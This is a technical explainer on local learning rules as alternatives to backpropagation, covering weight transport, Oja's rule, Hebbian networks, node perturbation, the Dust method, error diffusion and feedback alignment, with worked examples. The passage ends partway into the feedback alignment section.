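# Local learning rules as alternatives to backpropagation: credit assignment and learned features

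## What backpropagation does and what a local rule leaves out

Backpropagation is the standard method for training artificial neural networks. It computes how a small change in each of a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) would change the loss, a single score of the final output. It obtains all of these derivatives in one sweep from the last layer back to the first. A local learning rule updates a layer, or a group of layers, without that sweep. Both address credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each weight or unit contributed to an error and so how it should change.

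Proposals for local learning go back at least to the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949, yet backpropagation still trains almost every large network. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, surveyed the alternatives and found none that matched backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and fit with existing hardware. One question is whether a local rule can close that gap. Another is what features a network trained by such a rule learns, and how well they work on new data.

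### The backward recursion

A layered network turns an input $x$ into an output in steps. Layer $\ell$ takes the vector of activations $h_{\ell-1}$ from the layer below, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W_\ell$, and applies an activation function $\phi$ to each element of the result:

$$a_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1}, \qquad h_\ell = \phi(a_\ell), \qquad h_0 = x.$$

The function $\phi$ is usually nonlinear, because without a nonlinearity the stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last linear map, from the network's internal representation to class or word scores, is called the readout. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output $h_L$ is from a target $y$, for instance as half the squared difference.

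Training needs the derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to every weight. One could nudge each weight in turn and rerun the network, but a model with a billion weights would then need a billion extra runs for a single update. The chain rule offers a shortcut, because a weight in layer $\ell$ affects the loss only by way of $a_\ell$. Write $\delta_\ell = \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial a_\ell$ for the error signal at that layer. At the top,

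$$\delta_L = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_L} \odot \phi'(a_L),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication element by element. Lower down, $a_\ell$ affects the loss only by way of $a_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1}\phi(a_\ell)$, which gives the recursion

$$\delta_\ell = \left(W_{\ell+1}^{\top}\delta_{\ell+1}\right) \odot \phi'(a_\ell), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_\ell} = \delta_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}^{\top}.$$

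*Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023) uses the same derivation as the baseline for its survey of alternatives. The transpose appears because a unit in layer $\ell$ feeds many units in layer $\ell+1$, and its share of the error is the sum of their errors, each weighted by the strength of the forward connection. Gradient descent then moves every weight matrix a small step against its derivative, with step size $\eta$: $W_\ell \leftarrow W_\ell - \eta\, \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial W_\ell$.

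A network with three weights and no activation function shows the arithmetic. Let $h_1 = w_1 x$, $h_2 = w_2 h_1$ and the output be $w_3 h_2$. The input is $x = 1$, the weights are $w = (0.5, 2, -1)$, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The forward pass gives $h_1 = 0.5$, $h_2 = 1$ and an output of $-1$. The error, output minus target, is $-2$, so the loss is 2.

The backward pass starts at the output, where the derivative for $w_3$ is the error times $h_2$, the activation that $w_3$ multiplied, or $-2 \times 1 = -2$. The signal that reaches $h_2$ is the error times $w_3$, or $-2 \times -1 = 2$, so the derivative for $w_2$ is $2 \times h_1 = 1$. The signal that reaches $h_1$ is $2 \times w_2 = 4$, so the derivative for $w_1$ is $4 \times x = 4$. The gradient for $(w_1, w_2, w_3)$ is $(4, 1, -2)$. A step with $\eta = 0.01$ moves the weights to $(0.46, 1.99, -0.98)$ and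 lowers the loss from 2 to about 1.80.

### Four requirements

This calculation depends on four things that a brain or an unusual piece of hardware may be unable to supply.

Weight transport is the requirement that the backward pass use the transpose of the forward weights. In the example, the signal at $h_1$ is 4 only because the backward path multiplies by the same weight, 2, as the forward connection. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) credits the name to Stephen Grossberg in 1987. The requirement is easy to meet in software because the matrix is already in memory. It is a serious difficulty in a nervous system because chemical synapses carry signals one way, so any return path needs its own synapses, and something has to keep the two sets of strengths equal.

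Update locking is the wait before a layer can update its weights. The weight $w_1$ cannot change until $h_2$, the output and the loss have been computed and the error has come back through $w_3$ and $w_2$. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, use the term only for the wait until later layers have run forward, and use "backwards locking" when those layers must also return their derivatives. Ororbia's definition covers both waits, which makes it more useful for discussing whether a layer can learn on its own schedule. The narrower definition explains an apparent disagreement. Al Mubasher and Awad say that methods that send the output error straight to every layer relax update locking, while Jaderberg and colleagues class broadcast methods as still locked, because the output must exist before its error can be broadcast.

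Backpropagation also requires storing activations. The derivative for each weight matrix contains $h_{\ell-1}$, so the network has to keep $x$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ until the backward sweep reaches them. The sweep reaches the earliest layers last, so their activations stay in memory longest, and the total memory for activations grows with depth.

The last requirement is a global error, a single loss at the output whose derivative depends on the whole network. Suppose $w_3$ were $1$ instead of $-1$. The output would equal the target, and the derivative for $w_1$ would fall from 4 to 0. But the values observable at the first connection, $x$, $w_1$ and $h_1$, would not change, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

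Al Mubasher and Awad add the assumptions that neurons are differentiable and that recurrent networks are unrolled through time. These matter mainly for models whose neurons send spikes or that process sequences step by step.

### Why anyone wants to relax them

The oldest motive for studying local rules is to find one the brain could plausibly use. Besides the one-way synapses, Ororbia points to backpropagation's separate phases, which would require neurons to remember their forward activity until they learn from it and something to time the switches between the forward and backward passes. If the cortex learns deep hierarchies of features, it presumably does so some other way, and a working local rule would be a candidate explanation.

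Engineers are interested in local rules for a different reason, which is to save memory and train layers in parallel. A layer that can update as soon as it has run does not need to store its activations for a later backward pass, and different layers can train at the same time on different machines. Jaderberg and colleagues give the example of a shared model that serves many downstream modules and, under backpropagation, trains only as fast as the slowest of them. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) adds that local rules reduce traffic between layers and may save energy where communication is the bottleneck.

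These gains depend heavily on the hardware. Graphics processors excel at the large, dense, synchronised matrix multiplications that backpropagation generates. Al Mubasher and Awad note that sparse, asynchronous local updates typically use these processors less efficiently. A local rule may therefore run no faster than backpropagation on them.

The case for local rules looks stronger for analogue hardware, where light, currents or mechanical parts carry out the computation. Such a device may have no practical way to run its operations in reverse. A common workaround computes the gradients in a digital simulation of the device, but *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (2026) warns that small mismatches between device and simulation can compound across layers and destabilise training. The workaround also limits the physical network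 to a size that a conventional computer can simulate. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) says that the success of analogue networks depends largely on good local training, and that no such method had yet equalled backpropagation even in simulation. That second claim is a little sweeping, since Al Mubasher and Awad report a refinement of random feedback that comes within half a percentage point of backpropagation on ImageNet, a large photograph-classification benchmark, with a modest-sized network, although their method still sends an error backward.

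### How local is local?

Whether a learning rule is local depends on which variables count as available at a connection. Backpropagation updates each connection by the product of the error at the receiving unit and the activity of the sending unit. In *A Theory of Local Learning*, Baldi and Sadowski (2015) point out that this rule is local if the error counts as available at the connection. They therefore propose first stating which variables are local, then specifying how the rule combines them.

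At the strictest level the variables belong to one synapse. The change in the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is then

$$\Delta w_{ij} = F(O_i, O_j, w_{ij}),$$

where $O_i$ and $O_j$ are the activities at its two ends. Hebb's rule, in its simplest form, makes $F$ proportional to the product $O_i O_j$. Baldi and Sadowski argue that stacking rules of this kind can yield interesting representations but cannot learn complex input-output functions, even with targets available at the top layer. Some channel has to carry information about the targets down to the deep weights. If they are right, every local rule that succeeds on a hard supervised task contains such a channel somewhere, and it is worth looking for it.

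A looser standard lets a rule use anything within one layer, including a target or a small predictor attached to that layer. An even looser standard lets it use anything within a block, which is a group of consecutive layers. The layers in a block train together by ordinary backpropagation, but no gradient passes between blocks. A block usually gets its loss from an auxiliary head, a small extra network that turns the block's output into a prediction.

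Software isolates blocks with a stop-gradient, an operation that passes a value forward unchanged but passes no derivative back. If we put one between $h_1$ and $w_2$ in the three-weight network, the output is still $-1$ and the loss still 2, but the gradient becomes $(0, 1, -2)$. The first weight now has a gradient of zero, so it will never change unless it gets a training signal from somewhere else.

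There are two broad strategies for supplying that signal. The first is to approximate the global gradient by another route. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) reviews weight mirrors and related methods. Weight mirrors inject noise into each layer and use the resulting correlations to estimate the transposed weights. Jaderberg and colleagues proposed synthetic gradients, in which a small model attached to a layer predicts the derivative from the layer's activations. The layer updates immediately using this prediction, and the model is later corrected against a better estimate passed back from above. The layer no longer has to wait for that estimate, but the global error still trains the predictor.

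The other strategy gives each block of the network its own objective, such as classifying the input from that block's output alone, without trying to reproduce the global gradient. A layer trained this way may update its weights in a different direction than it would under backpropagation, but the training can still succeed if the layers above can use the result.

### Measuring the signal and the features

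For methods that approximate the gradient there is a direct test. The gradient cosine compares the rule's version of the gradient, $u$, with the true gradient $g$:

$$\cos(u, g) = \frac{u \cdot g}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert g \rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. To a first approximation, any positive value means that a small enough step along $-u$ lowers the loss. But the value can make a rule look better than it is. The stop-gradient version of the three-weight network scores $5/\sqrt{5 \times 21}$, about 0.49, even though its first weight learns nothing. Values for each layer are therefore more informative than one value for the whole network.

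A positive cosine between the update and the true gradient also doesn't guarantee that training reaches a good solution. In *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces*, Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues (2017) prove that training with approximate gradients converges to a solution of the original problem if, at every step, the error in the update is at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of the true gradient's length. This condition limits the update's size as well as its direction. It becomes harder to meet as training nears a solution, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero and the error has to shrink with it.

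A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to the frozen activations of one layer to measure how well a simple readout can classify from that layer's features. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses a stop-gradient to keep the probes from affecting the model. On ResNet-50, a deep image classifier trained by backpropagation on ImageNet, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 94% after the first group of layers measured and 31% after the last, with only one tiny reversal. No loss acted directly on the middle layers, so this steady improvement was a by-product of reducing the loss at the output.

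A layer can score well on a probe without having learned anything. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio put probes on a small convolutional network before any training, and the random layers alone reduced the test error from 8% to 2%. Feature learning means that training changes the internal representation, rather than only refitting the readout on nearly fixed features, so a probe can detect it only by comparison with the untrained network.

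Probes also cannot tell whether two networks organise their inputs in the same way. For that, researchers often turn to centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced as an index for comparing layers. Show the same $n$ examples to both networks. For each network, make an $n \times n$ table of how similar every pair of examples looks in the chosen layer, and centre it. CKA is the cosine between the two tables. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations, one row per example, with the mean of each column subtracted, the linear version is

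$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotations of the feature space, reorderings of the units and uniform rescaling.

CKA does not ignore arbitrary invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues defend that choice because an index that did would give the same answer for any full-rank representations with at least as many units as there are examples. As a result, CKA and probes can disagree. If one of two uncorrelated features of equal variance is stretched tenfold, any linear readout of the old features has an exact counterpart on the new ones, yet the CKA between the two versions is only about 0.71. CKA scores also call for some caution because Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding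 Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found that CKA and its rivals often disagree on basic questions, such as whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

### Equal accuracy, different features

Two networks with the same accuracy can have different features. For example, the three-weight network computes the same function of $x$ with weights $(1, 1, -1)$ as with $(0.5, 2, -1)$, but with the first set $h_1$ is twice as large and the gradient is $(2, 2, -2)$.

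Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the general case for linear networks with two weight matrices. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations but not the output. They used this freedom to make the hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant in a network that perfectly solved a task about a hierarchy of items. The pattern of similarities between inputs in the hidden layer becomes unique only under an extra condition, such as minimizing the total weight norm.

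Braun and colleagues show that robustness to noise in the weights forces the hidden layer to reflect the task, but low error on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. Their theorems describe the whole set of solutions, regardless of how a network reached them, so they don't determine which solution a particular learning rule will lead to.

Czarnecki and colleagues trained networks with 20 hidden layers on MNIST, by backpropagation and with synthetic gradients, and got similar errors. Under backpropagation, the correlations between examples had almost reached their final pattern after nine layers. With a synthetic gradient between every pair of layers, each layer made a small correction to the pattern. In a third network, with one synthetic gradient in the middle, the layers below it developed visibly different representations, yet probes there reached 100% training accuracy after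 two hidden layers, just as they did under backpropagation. MNIST is easy enough that probes soon reach perfect training accuracy, so their accuracy might have differed between the networks on harder data.

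## Learning from correlations alone or from one broadcast score

Baldi and Sadowski argue that deep weights need some channel from the targets. A purely Hebbian layer has no such channel. In a network that learns by perturbation, the channel sends every unit the same single number, the change in the loss.

### Oja's rule

For a single linear unit with mean-zero inputs $x$, weights $w$ and output $y = w \cdot x$, Hebb's rule changes the weights by $\Delta w = \eta\, y\, x$. On average this equals $\eta\, C w$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Repeating this update makes the weights grow exponentially, so the rule needs a way to limit their size.

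In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja derived one by rescaling the weights to length one after every step. If $w$ has length one and $\eta$ is small, the length of $w + \eta y x$ is about $1 + \eta y^2$. Dividing by that length and dropping terms in $\eta^2$ gives

$$\Delta w = \eta\, y\,(x - y\,w).$$

The extra term is a decay that depends only on the unit's own output and weight, so the rule is still local to the synapse.

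To see where the weights end up, average over the inputs: $dw/dt = Cw - s\,w$, with $s = w^{\top} C w$. Write $w$ as a sum of the eigenvectors $e_k$ of $C$ with coefficients $c_k$, and let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the inputs along $e_k$, largest first. Each coefficient then follows $dc_k/dt = (\lambda_k - s)\,c_k$. The term $s$ is the same for all of them and cancels from their ratios:

$$\frac{c_k(t)}{c_1(t)} = \frac{c_k(0)}{c_1(0)}\, e^{-(\lambda_1 - \lambda_k)t}.$$

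If $\lambda_1$ is strictly the largest and $c_1$ does not start at exactly zero, every component of $w$ except $c_1$ therefore goes to zero. The squared length of $w$ changes at the rate $2s(1 - \lVert w \rVert^2)$, which makes it approach one. So $w$ converges to $e_1$ or $-e_1$, the leading principal component, which is the direction in which the inputs vary most.

Suppose there are two inputs, each with variance 3, and their covariance is 1:

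$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance is 4 along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and 2 along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The starting weights $(1, 0)$ give $Cw = (3, 1)$ and $s = 3$, so the average change is proportional to $(0, 1)$. The second weight grows, so $w$ turns towards the diagonal. When learning converges, the output is $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which keeps two thirds of the total variance.

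Now suppose the label depends on whether $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is uncorrelated with the sum. For Gaussian inputs the two are also independent, so no readout of this unit can do better than guessing. If the label depended on $x_1 + x_2$ instead, the same feature would be ideal. The inputs have the same covariance in both cases, so a rule that uses only the inputs learns the same feature in both.

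A second unit can recover the lost direction if an anti-Hebbian connection, which grows more inhibitory when two units are active together, keeps it from learning the same direction as the first. But a linear layer that keeps every direction only rotates its input. A layer that compresses has to discard something, and the statistics of the inputs determine what a Hebbian layer discards. How well this works depends on whether the common patterns in the data are the useful ones.

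### Stacked Hebbian layers

For natural images they often are, up to a point. SoftHebb, which Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) scaled up in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, makes the units in a layer compete. If $u_k = w_k \cdot x$ is the response of unit $k$, a softmax turns the responses into shares $y_k$ that sum to one, and the update is

$$\Delta w_k = \eta\, y_k\,(x - u_k\, w_k).$$

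This is Oja's rule, except that the unit's share of the competition replaces its output in one of the two places where the output appears. The winning unit's weights move towards the current input. In the deep version, the losing units get an update with the opposite sign, which drives their weights towards other patterns. With up to five such layers and a linear classifier on top, the network scored 99.4% on MNIST and 80.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet it scored 27.3%, compared with about 75% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained by backpropagation.

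CIFAR-10 scores for this family have changed little since. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu, 2026) reports 80.1%, and 47.6% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. The network passes each image through fixed edge and colour filters and then through four competitive layers with about 1.2 million weights. The updates combine a Hebbian term, an anti-Hebbian term that decorrelates the units and a term that improves each layer's reconstruction of its own input. Removing the anti-Hebbian term lowered accuracy the most, by 5.5 percentage points. The labels train only the final linear classifier, and a stop-gradient prevents that training from changing the features, although the team used validation accuracy to choose settings.

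The most informative result in the paper is probably that the control without any learning scored 61.4% on CIFAR-10. Fatan Serj and colleagues read this as evidence that plasticity, rather than the hand-designed front end alone, accounts for most of the gain. That reading is generous, because the untrained architecture scores about 51 points above the 10% expected from guessing, while learning adds about 19. Still, 19 points is a real change in the representation, and assigning each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector already gives 78.3%.

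A convolutional network of the same size, trained end to end, scored 5.7 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 points higher on CIFAR-100. When Fatan Serj and colleagues removed the stop-gradient from their own network, so that label gradients could reach the features, accuracy rose by 3.3 and 4.2 points respectively. This suggests that missing label information explains a good part of the gap. It also fits the two-input example, in that the features are useful but nothing steers them towards the distinctions between labelled classes. This reduces accuracy more when there are more classes and the differences between them are finer.

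### Node perturbation

The simplest way to use the labels is to send every unit one score for the whole network's performance. Node perturbation adds small random noise to the units' activations, measures how the loss changes, and reinforces the noise that lowered it. Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad (2023), in *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, present it as an option for networks with discontinuities or noisy units, where backpropagation is awkward to apply.

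Let $g$ be the vector of true derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs of all $n$ perturbed units. Add noise $\sigma\epsilon$, where the entries of $\epsilon$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. For small $\sigma$ the loss changes by about $\sigma\, g \cdot \epsilon$. Each unit multiplies this change by its own noise and divides by $\sigma$:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\Delta \mathcal{L}}{\sigma}\,\epsilon_i \;\approx\; g_i\,\epsilon_i^2 \;+\; \sum_{j \neq i} g_j\,\epsilon_j\,\epsilon_i.$$

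The first term averages to $g_i$ because $\epsilon_i^2$ averages to 1. The second averages to zero because the noise at different units is independent. So the estimate is right on average, apart from the error from the small-$\sigma$ approximation. The weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ then changes by $-\eta\,\hat g_i h_j$, where $h_j$ is the activity of unit $j$.

The second term is the trouble. It contains the effects of every other unit's noise on the shared loss, and unit $i$ can't separate them from its own. For Gaussian noise the variance of $\hat g_i$ is $\lVert g \rVert^2 + g_i^2$, and summing over all units gives

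$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g \rVert^2 = (n+1)\,\lVert g \rVert^2.$$

With a thousand units, the squared error of one gradient estimate is about a thousand times the squared length of the gradient. Averaging $P$ independent estimates divides this squared error by $P$, so the number of trials needed to keep the relative error fixed grows in proportion to the number of units, $n$.

The three-weight network from the previous section makes this concrete. The derivatives for its two hidden activations and its output are $(4, 2, -2)$. Let the noise at each be plus or minus one unit of $\sigma$. These four patterns give:

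| Noise pattern | Change in loss, divided by $\sigma$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 1)$ | 4 | $(4, 4, 4)$ |
| $(1, 1, -1)$ | 8 | $(8, 8, -8)$ |
| $(1, -1, 1)$ | 0 | $(0, 0, 0)$ |
| $(1, -1, -1)$ | 4 | $(4, -4, -4)$ |

None of the four is correct, and the third gives no update at all, yet their average is exactly $(4, 2, -2)$.

Weight perturbation applies the same idea to the weights, so the variance grows with the number of weights. This is usually much worse, since a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) also points out that weight perturbation holds one random change fixed over a whole batch of examples, while node perturbation can draw fresh noise for every example and so test many noise patterns in one pass over the batch. Weight perturbation with $P$ patterns needs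 $P + 1$ forward passes per update, so the paper makes separate comparisons at equal numbers of updates, equal passes over the data and equal running time. Its longest runs take about 450,000 updates on MNIST.

Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) point out in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding* that the compute for one update grows with the square of model size if both the number of perturbations and the compute for a forward pass grow in proportion to the number of weights.

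### Forward gradients and smaller losses

Forward gradients remove the small-$\sigma$ approximation by using forward-mode automatic differentiation, which carries a derivative along with the activations during the forward pass and yields $g \cdot \epsilon$ exactly. Multiplying by $\epsilon$ gives the same estimator as before, with the same variance, because the variance comes from the random choice of direction. The squared cosine between the gradient and one random direction averages $1/n$. In a network with six layers of 1,024 units and about 8 million weights, a typical cosine would be about 0.0003 for a random direction in weight space and 0.01 for one in activation space.

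Ren, Kornblith and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses*, reduce the variance by perturbing activations instead of weights and by replacing the single output loss with many local ones, attached to separate blocks, image patches and groups of channels. A stop-gradient isolates each loss, so noise elsewhere in the network no longer enters a unit's estimate. If $K$ separate losses each cover $n/K$ units, the factor $n + 1$ falls to $n/K + 1$. With an architecture designed for this purpose, the method matched backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and outperformed earlier backpropagation-free methods on ImageNet, though it did worse than backpropagation there. However, the method estimates gradients of the local losses rather than of the original output loss, so a block receives no signal about how its output affects later blocks.

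Chaubard and colleagues make a similar trade for language models. They split the training text into clusters and train a separate small recurrent network on each by weight perturbation. With 8.44 million parameters and about 150 GPU-hours, two separate networks reached a test loss of 1.76 nats per byte (lower is better), compared with 2.00 to 2.11 for a single network. In a controlled comparison with four networks, using separate losses instead of a summed loss gave an advantage of only 0.035 after 1,000 updates, so lower variance may not explain the whole improvement. The networks cannot share features across clusters.

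One argument for forward-only methods is that they save memory by not storing activations. Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues tested this on fine-tuning language and vision-language models, using a stronger baseline than usual, backpropagation with checkpointing. Checkpointing stores only some activations and recomputes the rest. Checkpointed backpropagation was faster and more accurate than both forward gradients and loss-difference methods. Saving memory alone therefore seems a weak reason to switch from backpropagation if a model runs on ordinary hardware and has usable derivatives.

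### Dust

Until recently, the evidence suggested that a broadcast score could train only small networks or networks cut into pieces. In *Dust*, published by the research lab Q Labs in October 2026, Dahal, Mandal and colleagues used node perturbation to pretrain transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They describe it as the first method without derivatives to compete with backpropagation at that task.

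Dust draws independent noise at every token, the word or word fragment that a language model processes as a unit. The model predicts the next token at each position, so each position has its own loss. One forward pass over thousands of tokens therefore tests thousands of noise patterns and produces thousands of scores, whereas weight perturbation would produce one. Dahal and colleagues call the tokens a "virtual population", by analogy with evolution strategies, which test a population of randomly altered copies of a network.

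According to *逆伝播なしでTransformerを学習する「Dust」は何を変えるのか* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the work, Dust adds noise to the output of each linear layer at each token and uses the change in that token's loss as the reward. The average of the reward-weighted noise estimates the error at the layer's output, and multiplying this estimate by the layer's input gives the weight update. Attention layers need different treatment because they move information between positions, so noise at one token can change the loss at later tokens, which the token's own loss does not reflect. Dust therefore assigns them credit using an estimated error at the attention output.

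Dust's estimates align better with the true gradient as the population grows, and Dahal and colleagues report that they stay well aligned at every scale tested, up to 1 billion tokens. With large populations, Dust came close to backpropagation and beat it in several settings, but it needs substantially more compute to do this. According to technews, the paper does not propose Dust as a replacement for backpropagation at today's compute efficiency. Dahal and colleagues extrapolate that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as EGGROLL, a leading evolution strategy that perturbs weights, for budgets of a million tokens or more. However, EGGROLL is not a very strong baseline. In experiments by Chaubard and colleagues, it reached a loss of 2.21, worse than plain weight perturbation.

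Most surprisingly, a model with 243 million parameters outperformed one 120 times smaller at most population sizes, even though the variance formula implies that its gradient estimates are noisier for a given population. One possible explanation is that the formula counts error in every direction equally, while much of the larger model's extra noise falls in directions that barely affect the loss. Dahal and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that extra parameters give a larger search space with better geometry. Neither explanation is established, but the result shows that a larger relative variance need not lead to a worse model after training.

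How well Dust compares with backpropagation depends heavily on the optimiser. Q Labs' *Noise* (2026), a public contest for training without a backward pass, fixes a 37.7-million-parameter model and 10 million tokens of web text, which training may use only once. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Dust matches backpropagation. With AdamW, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, Dust reached a validation loss of 4.167, while backpropagation with Adam reached 3.769. These losses correspond to perplexities of 65 and 43, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Backpropagation with SGD is a weak baseline, since practitioners almost always pretrain transformers with Adam or a relative of it.

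The variance formula suggests one reason for the difference. For a single noise sample, the average of $\hat g_i^2$ is $\lVert g \rVert^2 + 2g_i^2$. With many units, the first term dominates and is the same for all of them, so the squared estimates that Adam averages differ little between units with large gradients and units with small ones. A larger population would gradually make this difference clearer.

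The Dust baseline took 1.76 hours to train. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one pass of backpropagation over the same data needs about $2.3 \times 10^{15}$ operations, which a data-centre GPU near its peak speed could do in a few seconds. Within ten days, contestants had cut the time to reach a loss of 4.2 from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds, partly by using several GPUs and writing faster code. On the separate track for lowest loss, the record fell to 3.676. This is lower than the loss for backpropagation with Adam, but backpropagation still does better with the same optimiser as the record entry.

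The change that improved both records most replaced random noise with a Hadamard cycle, a set of plus-and-minus patterns like the four in the table above. Over the full set, the cross terms cancel exactly, so the interference between units is zero, whereas random draws only make it small. Another entry measures credit once at the top of the network and passes it down to every block. This works because each transformer block adds its output to a running total, so an error at the top is a fair first guess at the error lower down. However, each block then receives a vector with many components rather than a single score.

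It is unclear how far these gains will extend beyond this setting. Q Labs says that most of the records are refinements tuned to it and that scaling will need more fundamental changes. It has announced a move to 30 million tokens. An unbiased estimate of the gradient pushes the weights in backpropagation's direction on average, so one would expect the two methods to learn similar features once the population is large. Similar losses don't establish this, for the reasons Braun and colleagues gave.

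### Error diffusion

Error diffusion sends each hidden unit the error of just one output, so it falls between broadcasting a single score and sending a full error vector. Isamu Kaneko proposed it around 2000 for networks that obey Dale's principle, the observation that a neuron's connections are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. *Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, extends it to tasks with many outputs.

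Each layer has an excitatory stream $p$ and an inhibitory stream $n$:

$$p_\ell = \phi(p_{\ell-1}W_{pp} - n_{\ell-1}W_{np} + b_p), \qquad n_\ell = \phi(n_{\ell-1}W_{nn} - p_{\ell-1}W_{pn} + b_n).$$

All the weights are zero or positive, and $\phi$ never decreases. Raising an excitatory unit can therefore only raise the excitatory units above it and lower the inhibitory ones, so it never lowers a positive output. Inhibitory units have the opposite effect. With one output, a broadcast error thus gives every unit the correct direction of change, but not the correct size, without any information about the weights above it. The update multiplies this error by the sending unit's activity and the slope of the receiving unit's activation function, which makes it a form of error-modulated Hebbian learning.

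The guarantee fails with ten classes because a hidden unit affects all ten outputs, and their errors can have different signs. Yamada and colleagues assign unit $i$ the error of output $i \bmod 10$, so units 3, 13 and 23 all learn from the error for class 3. For each image, one class has a positive error and nine have negative ones, which would mostly push activity down. The method corrects for this by subtracting each class's average error over the batch.

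The resulting network reached 96.7% accuracy on MNIST and 61.7% on CIFAR-10. Without centred errors, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 13.8%, barely above chance, while MNIST accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. The essential change for MNIST was a wider sigmoid activation, which keeps the slopes from vanishing. Without it, MNIST accuracy was 25.3%.

The CIFAR-10 score is almost the same as the 61.4% that Fatan Serj and colleagues got with fixed filters and no learning. The architectures differ too much for a strict comparison, but the similar scores show that an accuracy in the low sixties is weak evidence of learned features. Training and test accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the network underfits. Yamada and colleagues point out that the sign constraint may be partly responsible, along with the learning rule, because 37% of the weights ended at their lower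 limit.

They also used error diffusion inside PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, error diffusion scored 5,494 and backpropagation scored 3,520. Error diffusion without the sign constraint scored only 3,498, so the routing of errors cannot by itself explain the higher score. On Craftax, a harder game of exploration and survival, the constrained version scored 20.9 and backpropagation scored 27.0.

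Direct feedback alignment, by comparison, sends the whole output error to every hidden layer through fixed random weights. It scored 97.6% on MNIST and 69.1% on CIFAR-10 without the sign constraint, but only 19.8 on Craftax.

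## Sending the error back through random weights

Direct feedback alignment descends from a method that keeps backpropagation's layer-by-layer path and removes only weight transport. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, showed that random weights can often do the job of the transposed ones. In their method, feedback alignment, a random matrix $B_{\ell+1}$ replaces $W_{\ell+1}^{\top}$ and stays fixed throughout training:

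$$\delta_\ell = \left(B_{\ell+1}\,\delta_{\ell+1}\right) \odot \phi'(a_\ell).$$

The rest of the algorithm is the same as in backpropagation. A hidden layer still receives one error per unit, but the feedback weights contain no information about the forward weights above it.

### Why the forward weights come to agree

In the three-weight network, let both feedback weights be $+1$. They stand in for $w_3 = -1$ and $w_2 = 2$, so the upper one has the wrong sign. The output error is $-2$, and the backward path carries $-2$ to both hidden activations, where the true derivatives are 2 and 4. The resulting substitute for the gradient is $(-2, -1, -2)$ instead of $(4, 1, -2)$, a gradient cosine of about $-0.36$. Only $w_3$ moves the right way. With a step size of 0.1, training goes like this:

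| Updates | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $h_2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.10 | −0.80 | 1.47 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2.25 | −0.48 | 2.07 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 2.44 | −0.07 | 2.72 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 2.57 | +0.25 | 3.17 | 0.02 |

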